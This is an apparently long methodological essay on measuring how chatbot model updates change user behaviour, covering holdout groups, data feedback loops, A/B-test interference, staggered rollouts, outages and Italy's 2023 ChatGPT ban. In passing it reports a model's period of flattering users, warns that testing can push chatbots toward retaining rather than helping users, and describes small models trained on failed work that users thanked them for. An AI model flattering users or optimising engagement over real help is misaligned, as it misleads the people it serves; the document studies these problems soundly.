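Keeping an old model running takes computers and staff, however few people use it. The *Model Release Notes* say that OpenAI retires older models with limited use to serve newer ones better. But Turley said that cost played no part in the August 2025 removal of GPT-4o, which was meant to make ChatGPT simpler. A provider can also keep the group on a model that it still serves elsewhere. For example, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available in the API for the time being.

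Safety is a stronger objection, because a frozen model keeps its faults. If researchers find a way to get dangerous instructions out of it, or it responds badly to people in distress, the company can't leave the model unchanged for the sake of the experiment. It can fix the fault, record the date, and analyse the months before and after separately. If the fix would change the model too much, the company should stop the test.

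Holdout users may also get worse answers for months, including about their health. A new model is not always better than the old one, and users held out in April 2025 would have avoided several days of flattery from the newer one. But the company can't know in advance whether a new model will be worse, and it would be hard to justify withholding one it already knows gives much safer medical advice.

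Facebook did not tell its holdout users about the experiment. This keeps behaviour natural but gives people no chance to refuse. A chatbot provider could instead ask users to volunteer for experiments that may delay their access to new models, then randomly assign the volunteers to the older or newer model. The comparison would still be fair because both groups would consist of volunteers, though the result might not apply to people who declined. Volunteers should be able to leave the holdout at any time, and the analyst would still count them in their original group. It would be better to exclude customers who paid for a subscription to get the newest model.

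### Why users who choose an old model are not a holdout

People who choose to keep using an old model may differ from other users, so comparing the two groups can mislead an analyst. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It had brought the model back after some Plus and Pro subscribers said they needed more time to move certain work, such as generating creative ideas, and preferred its conversational style and warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that when OpenAI announced the model's retirement, users protested partly because they found its replacement cold.

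Users who chose GPT-4o did so partly because they like warm conversation, so they may well ask for personal advice more often than others do. Suppose 45% of them ask for advice in a month, compared with 30% of people on the newer model. They might have asked just as often on the newer model, in which case the whole 15-point gap would come from differences between the two groups of users rather than from the model.

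Comparing each person with their own past helps only a little. Most of these users would have used GPT-4o when it was the default, so their earlier data don't show what they would have asked a different model. People also leave an old model at different times, often because their needs have changed.

### What AI companies have published

No AI company seems to have publicly described keeping randomly chosen chatbot users on an older model for months. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI describes small A/B tests but doesn't say how long they lasted. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024), a study of the music service Pandora, notes that many business experiments run for days or weeks because companies want quick results.

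Companies may still run long holdouts privately. Collis and colleagues write that they "stumbled upon" Facebook's holdout, which had already existed for years. OpenAI has bought Statsig, a company that makes software for such tests. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* mentions the purchase and warns that testing could push chatbots towards keeping users instead of helping them.

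According to *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, a 2026 Google paper, every team that builds language models has trouble separating the effects of an update from those of marketing, media coverage and seasonal demand. This suggests that developers still lack a standard way to measure an update's effects. The paper proposes a method that needs no holdout group. If a new version improves a lot at coding but only slightly at writing, and people who mostly code then increase their use more than people who mostly write, the model may be the reason. But programmers might also use the chatbot more because their employers have started to encourage it. Randomly assigning users to the old or new model would have balanced that difference between the groups.

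## When the comparison group and the new model share training data

A holdout shows how a new model changes what users type and how they rate replies, but not what the next model will learn from those changes, which depends on how the developer selects and uses the data. For example, requests for personal advice could rise by 4 points without affecting the next model if the developer trains on a fixed number of conversations per topic. The developer has to train models to measure how changes in the data affect them.

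### Training one model on each group's data

The developer trains two copies of the same starting model, one on data from users of the new model and the other on data from the holdout. The number of users, the mix of other training data and the settings are the same for both. The developer then gives both copies the same prompts and compares the replies. Only the source of the user data differs, so any difference in the replies comes from that data or from chance.

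In an invented example, the old model asks how the user is feeling on 20% of practical questions, such as how to end a lease, and the new model asks on 30%. Compared with the holdout, the new model raises requests for personal advice by 4 points. The copy trained on the holdout's data asks about feelings on 20% of the fixed prompts, and the other copy asks on 22%. The 2-point difference is the data-to-model effect on this habit.

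Two training runs produce somewhat different models by chance, even when nothing about the users has changed. If the result varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and a real 2-point effect would be hard to tell from noise. The developer would need about four runs per group, each on a fresh sample of users, to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Testing the original two models on more prompts would not help, because it would only measure those two models more precisely.

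The conversations also contain the chatbot's replies. If the developer trains on whole conversations, the copy may learn to ask about feelings by imitating the new model, even if users' messages haven't changed. To isolate the users' contribution, the developer can keep the users' opening messages and have the same model write the replies for both groups. This does not work for ratings, because each rating applies to the reply the user saw.

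### How much a loop amplifies a change

Suppose each unit of change in the model changes the data by $a$ units, and each unit of change in the data changes the next model by $b$ units. In the example, a 10-point change in the model moved the data by 4 points, so $a = 0.4$. Those 4 points moved the next model by 2 points, so $b = 0.5$. The product $ab$ is 0.2, so a fifth of any change in one model reappears in the next.

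Suppose the new model asks about feelings more often because the developer changed its training recipe, and that the developer keeps the new recipe. Write $u$ for the recipe's direct effect on every model, here 10 points, and $x_t$ for the total change in generation $t$. Then

$$x_{t+1} = u + ab\,x_t$$

The first generation changes by 10 points, the second by 12, the third by 12.4. The additions keep shrinking, and for $ab$ between 0 and 1 the total approaches

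$$u\left(1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{u}{1 - ab}$$

With $ab = 0.2$, the loop multiplies the recipe's effect by 1.25, from 10 points to 12.5. If the developer had dropped the recipe after one generation, the change would have faded from 10 points to 2 and then 0.4.

When $ab = 1$, each generation passes on its whole change and the recipe adds another 10 points, so the model never settles. When $ab$ is above 1, each step is larger than the last. The formula also becomes very sensitive to small errors in $ab$ as $ab$ approaches 1. With an error of 0.1 in either direction, an estimate of 0.2 gives a multiplier between 1.1 and 1.4, while an estimate of 0.8 gives one between 3.3 and 10.

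The developer can estimate $ab$ directly by dividing the 2-point difference between the two copies by the 10-point difference between the deployed models. This is safer than multiplying separate estimates of $a$ and $b$, because users may also have changed in ways that the share of advice requests does not capture.

Another method needs no extra training. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses the same kind of recursion and proves that three successive models are enough to recover the loop's strength. If the habit goes from 20% to 30% to 32%, the second step is a fifth of the first, so $ab$ is 0.2. But the proof assumes that nothing else changes. If a hard winter brought in more personal questions and pushed the third model to 35%, the same calculation would give an $ab$ of 0.5 and a multiplier of 2. AI companies change many things between generations, so this method would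 rarely be reliable for a chatbot.

The straight-line assumption fails when changes are large. Questions about feelings can't appear in replies to more than 100% of prompts, and users who welcome such a question once a week may resent it every day. Hardt shows that some curved responses still produce a linear recursion on another scale, such as log-odds instead of percentages. Averaging can also hide a strong loop. If $ab$ is 0.8 for conversations about relationships and 0 for an equal number about spreadsheets, the average $ab$ of 0.4 gives a multiplier of 1.67, but the true multipliers are 5 and 1, which average 3.

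Hardt is more optimistic about strong loops than most earlier theory. If clicks on an item depend 90% on how prominently the model displays it and 10% on its quality, repeated retraining still eventually ranks items by quality, because only quality stays the same from round to round. With those numbers, the first model's influence halves about every seven rounds, which would take more than three years for a chatbot retrained twice a year. The result also requires a stable signal, and it's unclear whether people have a fixed appetite for personal advice that no chatbot has influenced.

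### "Data Feedback Loops"

In 2022 Taori and Hashimoto studied a simpler loop, in which the model affects the answers in later training data but never the questions. They start with a dataset labelled by people. In each round, people label $m$ new examples, the current model labels another $k$, and the researchers add both to the dataset and train a new model on all of it.

They track a bias, such as the share of pictures that the model labels as showing a woman. If each newly trained model exaggerates the bias in its own training data by at most $\delta$, they prove that the total drift from the original human data never exceeds

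$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta = \frac{\delta}{1 - \frac{k}{m+k}}$$

The loop formula applies here too, with the error $\delta$ as the push that every generation adds and the model-labelled share of new data in place of $ab$. The multiplier is 5 when models label 80% of the new examples and 2 when they label half.

The first experiment used small pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. The share of pictures the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 points when models labelled 80% of the new data, and by 0.3 points when they labelled half. The second used photographs of activities in which women made up about 70% of the labels. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, so $\delta$ was large, and after 16 rounds the share had reached 97% in one condition and 95% in the other.

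Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to complete sentences. Models wrote 80% of the new completions. The researchers used the average number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model picked each word at random from the likelier options, this average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When the model searched for the single most likely completion, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the bound allowed. They think the bound failed because this second method doesn't guarantee a small $\delta$. A model that always gives the most common answer makes that answer more common in the next round, while one that varies its answers as people do roughly preserves the mix of answers.

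Fresh human data limits this drift by an amount that depends on whether the developer keeps the old data. According to Hardt's equations for language models, if 20% of each round's data is human and the developer discards earlier rounds, the first model's influence falls to about a tenth in ten rounds. If the developer keeps everything, the same reduction takes on the order of 100,000 rounds, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. Hardt assumes that every model reproduces its training data perfectly, so these figures leave out the error that Taori and Hashimoto's bound describes.

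### When both groups' data train both models

Many online services train their models on data from both groups in an A/B test. A video site, for example, may retrain its recommendation models every day on all users' clicks. Each group's behaviour then changes the model that the other group gets, which is a form of interference.

Take the earlier example, but suppose the company gives the old recipe to half of its users and the new recipe to the other half, and repeatedly retrains both models on the pooled data. Write $x_A$ and $x_B$ for the long-run changes in the old-recipe and new-recipe models. Both learn from the average of the two groups, so

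$$x_A = ab\,\frac{x_A + x_B}{2}, \qquad x_B = u + ab\,\frac{x_A + x_B}{2}$$

With $u = 10$ and $ab = 0.2$, the solution is $x_A = 1.25$ and $x_B = 11.25$. Multiplying by $a = 0.4$ gives the change in requests for personal advice:

| | Old recipe | New recipe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test with pooled data | +0.5 points | +4.5 points | 4 points |
| Each recipe given to all users | 0 | +5 points | 5 points |

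The test understates the effect of a full launch by a fifth. The feedback term is the same in both equations, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one group from the other, leaving only the recipe's direct effect. Changing the split between the groups would not correct this. If $ab$ were 0.8, the test would still show 4 points, but a full launch would produce 20.

An analyst would probably also mistake the half-point rise in the old-recipe group for organic change, although the new recipe caused it through the shared data. An A/A test can't reveal the problem, because two identical models generate the same kind of data.

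*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this error "symbiosis bias" and looks for it in a real recommender system. The company had randomly assigned whole countries either to the usual algorithm or to one that promoted recently published content. Among the countries with the usual algorithm, those whose users had tastes closer to the treated countries' also started watching more of the recently published content. Treated countries showed almost no such pattern. Leakage through training data would produce these results, but the researchers acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison of countries does not firmly establish the cause.

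Sharing data can make the worse algorithm look better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, compare algorithms that repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best record so far, so on its own it may settle on a poor one after a few unlucky results. A more exploratory algorithm keeps trying the others. When the two share data, the greedy algorithm learns from those trials without getting the low payoffs itself, and it scores higher in the test. A chatbot that asks clarifying questions might lose a test in the same way if its questions annoy some users but both models learn from the answers what people wanted.

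The test ranks the two algorithms correctly when the worse one is worse because it explores too much. Li and colleagues suggest checking whether this is the case by gradually moving users to the apparent winner and watching overall performance. If performance drops, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

### Keeping the data apart

One remedy is to train each model only on its own group's data. In the linear example, this gives exactly 5 points. But each model then learns from less data, which may hurt one model more than the other, especially if the groups differ in size.

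Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes weighting the data instead. A classifier estimates, for each record in the pool, the probability that it came from the new model's group. If $p$ is the share of users in that group and $g(x)$ is the classifier's estimate for record $x$, the record gets a weight of

$$\frac{g(x)}{p} \text{ for training the new model,} \qquad \frac{1 - g(x)}{1 - p} \text{ for the old one}$$

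Suppose the two groups are the same size and 60% of a certain kind of record comes from the new model's users. Each record of that kind then gets a weight of 1.2 for the new model and 0.8 for the old one. If the groups behave identically, every weight is 1 and both models can use all the data.

Si simulated a video site that changes how much its ranking depends on whether people finish a video. Each simulated test had 1.28 million users, divided equally, and Si ran it 100 times with each way of training. The table shows the results for the share of recommended videos that were short:

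| Training data | Average error | Spread between tests | False alarms in A/A tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.8 points | 0.2 | 4% |
| No retraining during the test | 1.1 points | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate | −0.3 points | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted | 0.2 points | 0.4 | 45% |

Weighting removed most of the error even though the classifier was only slightly better than guessing. When only 20% of users were in the new group, weighting's average error was still 0.2 points, while separate training's grew to −1.9 points.

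Separate training produced "significant" differences between identical recipes in 94% of tests (last column). The usual standard error treats each user as independent evidence, but all users in a group share one model, so an accident of training affects them all. The weighted method had the same problem to a lesser degree. Paired training of chatbots needs several runs per group for the same reason.

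*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise between full sharing and full separation of training data on a live system that bids for advertising space. A model's training data included a record from the other group only if that model would have ranked the chosen ad highly and bid nearly as much for it. The paper judged each method by how closely its model's results matched those of a reference model free of interference, which makes it the closest published work to the paired-training test. Filtered data came closer to the reference than either extreme, but the best filter depended on the setting.

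A company can also assign each cluster of similar users to one algorithm, as in the country experiment, so that most of the data that shape a user's recommendations come from their own group. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, clustering reduced the bias less than separate data did, at least with the settings they report in most detail. With clustering, each algorithm still had all the data, but the estimates were less precise.

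### What carries over to chatbots

Recommender systems may retrain within hours. A language model takes far more time and money to train, so both groups in a one- or two-week A/B test usually keep the model they started with, which leaves no time for interference through training data. Interference could still occur through smaller parts that the company updates more often, such as a reward model trained on both groups' ratings.

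A holdout that lasts for months is also fairly well protected, because its model is frozen. The new model's successors may train on the holdout's conversations, but if the holdout is 1% of users, this hardly weakens the feedback loop. In the linear example, the long-run difference would be 4.99 points instead of 5. A test that splits users in half and continues through a retraining is riskier.

Clustering is less promising for chatbots than for video sites, where one person's clicks mostly affect recommendations to people with similar tastes. A language model has one set of parameters for everyone, so what it learns from conversations in Brazil may change how it answers users in Norway.

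How developers choose and mix the data can also weaken or redirect a loop. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of a model for chatting with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, using conversations with earlier versions. Before training, Meta removed near-duplicate prompts, limited any one character to 3% of conversations, and adjusted the sample to match either the original traffic or targets set in advance. If a new model raised one character's share of conversations from 3% to 10%, the limit would keep that growth out of the training data, so $b$ is zero for that kind of change. Changes in how people talk to the character could still enter the training data.

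Meta relied mainly on preferences from trained annotators, because signals from users remained noisy even after filtering. It also used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up to help select training examples. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in seven-day A/B tests, by as much as 19.4% on one measure. These tests compare finished models, so they can't show how much of a gain came from user data that an earlier version had changed. Meta would have needed a second model, trained on data from users who had kept the older version, to measure that.

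A company can reduce the compute needed for paired training of a large chatbot by starting from a model that has finished its general training and repeating only the later stages, where user data matter most. Using a smaller model would reduce it further, though that model may react to the data differently. Either way, the company has to mix in other data in the usual proportions, because training on user conversations alone would probably exaggerate $b$. It also has to record which group each conversation came from, or it can't separate the data later.

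One recent experiment repeated training from feedback for many more rounds than Meta's 15 versions. Kongsilp (*Learning through Discernment*, 2026) fine-tuned small language models every night on their own work from that day, in 127 runs of up to a simulated year. The models shopped online or handled customer service for simulated users, and a judge chose which attempts to train on. Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. In another set of five runs, the judge was a separate model that read users' reactions and wrongly counted polite thanks as success. Three of those runs collapsed after the first night of training.

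The share of failed attempts in the training data strongly predicted how the two-week shopping runs ended, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Reading users accurately did not always prevent bad data. In customer service, users couldn't see whether the model had completed their request, and 80% of the attempts selected for training were failures that users had thanked the model for.

A single multiplier can't describe a model that improves for weeks and then declines, and a paired test on the first round of data would have missed the decline. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so a large chatbot trained on a broader mix of data may be more stable. The simulated users never learned from the model or changed what they asked for, so the experiment doesn't include the part of the loop that a holdout measures.

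## Estimating effects from staggered rollouts, country bans and outages

Even without a holdout, a company may have released its new model to some users before others. Governments sometimes block a chatbot in one country, and services sometimes crash for a few hours. In each case, some people lack a model that similar people can use, often for reasons unrelated to what they want to ask. Economists call this a natural experiment. It provides weaker evidence than random assignment because the analyst has to argue that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

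### Subtracting the change in a comparison group

Suppose a company releases a new model in Spain in April but not in Portugal until the autumn. The table shows the share of queries that ask for personal advice (the numbers are invented):

| | March | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (new model from April) | 5% | 9% | +4 points |
| Portugal (old model) | 4% | 6% | +2 points |
| Spain minus Portugal | 1 point | 3 points | **+2 points** |

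Spain's share rose by 4 points between March and May, but Portugal's rose by 2 points without the new model. Difference-in-differences subtracts Portugal's change from Spain's, which leaves 2 points. The gap between the two countries in May was 3 points, but that includes the 1-point lead Spain already had in March.

This estimate relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the treatment, the average outcomes of the two groups would have followed parallel paths (Callaway and Sant'Anna, *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, 2018). Here, that means Spain's share would have risen from 5% to 7% under the old model. Australia would be a poor comparison for Spain because its school year runs on a different calendar, so homework queries rise and fall at different times.

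Earlier months can make the assumption more or less plausible, though nobody can observe what would have happened in Spain without the release. The analyst computes the gap between the countries in each month and compares it with the gap in March, the last month before the release. If the gap stayed at about one point from October to March, the assumption looks reasonable. If it had been widening by half a point a month, one of the 2 points would probably have appeared even without the release. A steady gap still can't rule out something new in April, such as a Spanish phone company giving its customers free subscriptions.

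The result also depends on whether we assume that, without the new model, both countries' shares would have risen by the same number of points or by the same percentage. Portugal's share rose by 2 points, or 50%. If Spain's share would also have risen by 50%, it would have reached 7.5%, and the new model's effect would be only 1.5 points.

### When groups start at different times

Companies often release a model in several stages. The obvious way to estimate its effect is a panel regression with one constant for each user or group and one for each month. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved that this regression's estimate is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two periods. Some of these comparisons use a group that already has the new model as the control for a group that is just getting it.

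Using the early group as a comparison for the late group doesn't bias the estimate if the model has its full effect at once and the effect then stays constant. The early group's share is higher, but the model is no longer changing it. But if the effect grows as users learn, the regression subtracts that growth from the late group's estimate.

In the next invented example, three equal-sized groups of countries get a new model at different times. Organic change adds 1 point a month everywhere. The new model adds 2 points in a group's first month and 6 points in its second.

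| New model from | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| May | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| July | 4% | 5% | 6% |

With data for only the first two groups, the regression estimates an effect of zero because it gives equal weight to two comparisons. From March to April, the April group rises by 3 points and the May group by 1, which correctly gives an effect of 2 points. From April to May, the May group rises by 3 points and the April group by 5, which gives −2 points. The true effects in the three group-months with the new model are 2, 6 and 2 points, an average of 3.3. Adding the July group raises the estimate to 2 points.

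The size of the problem depends on how much weight the misleading comparisons get, which software can list. An example on CRAN, an archive of packages for the programming language R, uses a study of school reform and later earnings. Comparisons that use states that reformed earlier as the benchmark for states that reformed later get only 5% of the weight, because 88% goes to comparisons with states that had no reform. If a chatbot company eventually gives everyone the new model, there is no group that never gets it, so the misleading comparisons can have much more weight.

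Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid them by estimating a separate effect for each starting group $g$ in each month $t$:

$$\text{ATT}(g,t) = (\bar{Y}_{g,t} - \bar{Y}_{g,g-1}) - (\bar{Y}_{C,t} - \bar{Y}_{C,g-1})$$

ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated. $\bar{Y}_{g,t}$ is the group's average in month $t$, and $g-1$ is the last month before it got the new model. $C$ is a comparison group, which may consist of everyone who still doesn't have the new model in month $t$, an option that *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of these methods, also describes. In the example:

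- April group in April: (7 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 2 points
- April group in May: (12 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 6 points
- May group in May: (8 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 2 points

The analyst can average all three estimates, or average them by time since the release, which gives 2 points for the first month and 6 for the second. Larger groups get more weight. From July on, every group has the new model, leaving no comparison group. To measure the effect after six months, a company has to make some users wait six months for the new model.

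Careful averaging doesn't correct for groups choosing when to start. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used this estimator, among others, on open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, at different times. Developers may adopt such a tool just as they are planning a burst of work, in which case they would have produced more code even without it.

### A rollout to support agents

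In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a rollout whose timing had more to do with logistics. A software company gave its customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, a tool built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. During customer chats, the tool suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. The data cover 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got the tool, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021.

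Each agent had to attend a three-hour training session before getting the tool. Only two people ran these sessions, and managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers wouldn't have to wait. The company also had a limited number of licences. Colleagues doing the same job therefore got the tool in different months.

The tool raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15%. This estimate comes from a regression with constants for each agent, month and length of service. Without the agent constants, the estimate was 24%, partly because agents who got the tool had already been resolving more problems than agents who never got it. Newer estimators, including Callaway and Sant'Anna's, gave similar, mostly larger estimates. The effect appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then levelled off, so there was little growth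 to bias the usual regression.

Managers still chose who got the tool first, and they may have favoured agents who were about to improve. To check for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date on which anyone in an agent's team first got the tool to predict when that agent would get it. The estimated effect rose from 0.30 to 0.55 problems per hour. This supports the conclusion that the tool helped, but the size of the effect is less certain than the 15% figure suggests.

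The agents' writing changed too. The researchers turned each agent's chats into embeddings and compared them with the same agent's chats from the month before the tool. The similarity had been steady at 0.67, where 1 means identical, and it fell by about half of its usual variation within an agent after the agent got the tool. Weaker agents' writing changed more than the best agents' writing did. The similarity between these two groups rose from 0.55 to 0.61, but stayed the same among agents without the tool.

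Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because customers may have brought different problems. The measure also can't separate what agents learned from what they copied. Agents followed 38% of the tool's suggestions on average, so some of the text in their chats came from the tool.

The tool learned from conversations by the company's best agents, which could create a feedback loop. These agents followed its suggestions more often over time, even though their chats became slightly worse. A later version trained on those chats would have fewer original solutions to learn from. The study found no such decline during the period it covered.

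### Outages as experiments

If agents have learned from a tool, they should still do better when it fails. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using the tool's outages, which lasted from minutes to hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed the system. Almost all chats that morning contained no suggestion, compared with the usual 30–40%.

Agents finished chats 10–15% faster when the tool was working than they had before they got it. In outages a month after they got it, they were not much faster than before, but in outages after three months they were. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start became faster during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them did not.

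This suggests that agents learned something that lasted. But the estimates are noisy, and agents appear to have saved more time during outages (15–25%) than when the tool was working. The researchers think that chats during outages may have been different. They measured only how long these chats took, not how agents wrote, so the study doesn't show that agents kept the tool's phrasing. One could test that by using the same embeddings to compare chats during outages with each agent's chats from before the tool.

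A chatbot provider could use an outage to compare two model versions if only the new one goes down and the old one answers in its place. Comparing the affected users during the outage with users who had the old model all along gives the learned effect, as with the switch at the end of a holdout. Comparing them with users whose new model kept working gives the immediate effect. Both comparisons require groups that were alike to begin with.

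An outage gives a more reliable estimate of the model's effect when its cause is unrelated to what users want to ask, as with a load test. If heavy demand the night before an exam causes a crash, that night's queries would have been unusual anyway. Even with an unrelated cause, some users will notice the different replies and come back later, leaving a more patient group in the data.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

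On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later. Two papers by the same economists used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and collaborate on code, and reached very different conclusions.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France. Its abstract reports that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT. That figure covers only releases (finished versions of software that others can download) by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%. Their total activity did not change significantly,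 and the study found no effect on releases over the next three working days.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaces the first paper, found no significant effect on overall output. It followed 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. It measured whether each user produced any of several kinds of output each day. Less experienced users, those with accounts from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT. This may be because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that took time to fix.

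The result for all users depends on how the analyst handles trends. In the main estimate, which allows Italy and the comparison countries to follow separate straight-line trends, the share of Italian users with some output rose by a statistically insignificant 0.6 percentage points. Without separate trends, the rise is 1.2 points on an average of 23%, and is highly significant. Four days of pre-ban data are too few to show which estimate is right. The paper's tests found no sign that trends diverged before the ban, but they would probably have missed a small divergence. The paper also reports mostly insignificant effects when the same analysis is applied to an imaginary ban a week earlier and to the week before Easter 2022.

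Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 0-to-100 scale. Over the week, about 9% more people than expected used hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides where users are. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard also remained available. The studies therefore measure the loss of easy access to one chatbot rather than of all AI help.

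Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that their estimates are a lower bound because some users kept their access. This assumes that getting around the ban took no time, but their first paper attributes the drop in releases largely to the time people spent doing so. VPNs can also put affected people in the comparison group when a provider uses such a ban to study its own data. For example, an Italian who connects through Paris appears in the logs as a French user.

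Studies of financial markets found larger effects. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) estimated that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by about 9% during the ban. A slightly later draft by Bertomeu and colleagues reports a stronger effect for smaller firms. These results are compatible with the small effects on programmers, because share prices reflect what investors expect over many years. Investors may have feared that Italy would regulate AI more strictly long after the ban ended.

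Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues have a better comparison group in their second study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*. They report that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same firm. News about the firm would have reached both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference. Software for detecting AI-written text also indicated that the Italian analysts used AI less, which suggests that the ban affected them despite VPNs.

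The end of a ban provides another check. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares GitHub users in Italy with users in France or Portugal before, during and after the ban. A change caused by the ban should shrink once access returns, whereas an unrelated trend would continue. But people may keep habits they formed during the ban. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) develops estimators for treatments that can decrease as well as increase and whose past values may still affect outcomes.

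### Fewer posts on Stack Overflow

Differences in access between countries also helped researchers study ChatGPT's effect on public text. In the 2023 preprint *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. They estimated that ChatGPT's release reduced weekly posts on Stack Overflow by 16%. PNAS Nexus published the study in 2024.

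The researchers also conclude that ChatGPT replaced Stack Overflow more readily for programming languages with more training data. This supports their explanation, because a general loss of interest in the site would not obviously follow that pattern. However, ChatGPT also had some effect on the comparison sites, because some Russian and Chinese programmers used it through VPNs and some mathematicians used it too. This would make the estimate too small. Stack Overflow also banned AI-written answers soon after ChatGPT's release, so the ban could have caused part of the fall.

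The fall matters for feedback loops because AI developers train models on Stack Overflow posts. Programmers now send a chatbot company questions they once asked in public, along with follow-up messages that show whether the answers worked, and other AI developers can't train on these private conversations.

### Access to a chatbot and a change of version

A ban compares people who have a chatbot with people who don't. Diagnosing a feedback loop requires a comparison between two versions. For any outcome $Y$ that exists with or without a chatbot, such as the number of forum posts,

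$$Y(\text{new}) - Y(\text{none}) = \underbrace{[Y(\text{new}) - Y(\text{old})]}_{\text{effect of the version}} + \underbrace{[Y(\text{old}) - Y(\text{none})]}_{\text{effect of access}}$$

Suppose a forum would get 100 posts a day with no chatbots, 84 with the old model available and 82 with the new one. Access to the old model reduces posts by 16 a day, and replacing it with the new one reduces them by only two more. An analyst who attributed the whole fall of 18 to the new model would overstate its effect ninefold.

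Researchers can't use a ban to estimate how access affects queries and ratings, because people without a chatbot don't produce any. They can use it only to measure how access changes things outside the chatbot, such as code, forecasts and forum posts. Once a ban ends, a provider could still learn something from its own data. If returning users ask for less personal advice than before, relative to users in neighbouring countries, the habit of asking for it probably depended partly on regular use.

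A staged launch can be used to estimate the effect of a new model version if the users who get it early and those who get it later can all use the chatbot throughout and differ only in which model answers them. The launch order must also be unrelated to how queries would have changed without the new version. An order based on where the company has spare servers is promising. If the company starts where demand is growing fastest, parallel trends are unlikely. Starting with paying subscribers is also risky because their use may be changing faster than that of free users.

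As in a holdout, no other new feature should launch in only one group at the same time as the model. If Spain is also due to get a memory feature, launching it a month before the model would separate the immediate effects of the two, but users' response to the feature might still be growing when the model arrives. Publicity can also affect usage in Portugal before the model launches there, for example if users save difficult questions for it. The analyst should count only accounts that existed before the company announced the launch.

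Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study contains a rough comparison of versions. Agents who got the tool later started on a more recent version, and their first-month gains were about the same as those of earlier agents. That suggests the updates made little difference to productivity. But the later agents were different people, so a better version could have made up for a less promising group. Their training sessions may also have gone more smoothly.

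A launch by country gives the analyst fewer independent observations than there are users, because users in the same country share the same elections, holidays and advertising campaigns. If the company launches first in one of 20 similar countries, the analyst can calculate the same estimate for each of the other 19, as if the launch had happened there. If the real launch country shows the largest rise, the p-value is 1/20. With only four countries, it can't be lower than 1/4, however many people use the chatbot. Launching by region or by small groups of accounts gives the analyst more groups to compare, and if the company randomizes the launch order, the users still waiting serve as a holdout.

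## Looking for breaks at the dates of model updates

When a company gives every user the new model on the same day, no users remain on the old model for comparison. An analyst can still compare the days just before the update with the days just after it. Seasons, users' growing experience and the arrival of new users usually change a chatbot's traffic gradually, so a sudden break on the day of the update is more likely to come from the model.

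### A jump or a change in slope

Write $y_t$ for the outcome on day $t$, such as the share of queries that ask for personal advice. Let $T$ be the day of the update, and let $D_t$ be 1 from that day on and 0 before it. Regression discontinuity in time looks for a jump in level. *Temporal Discontinuity Designs*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses an equation of this form for days within a window around $T$:

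$$y_t = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 (t-T) + J D_t + \alpha_2 (t-T) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

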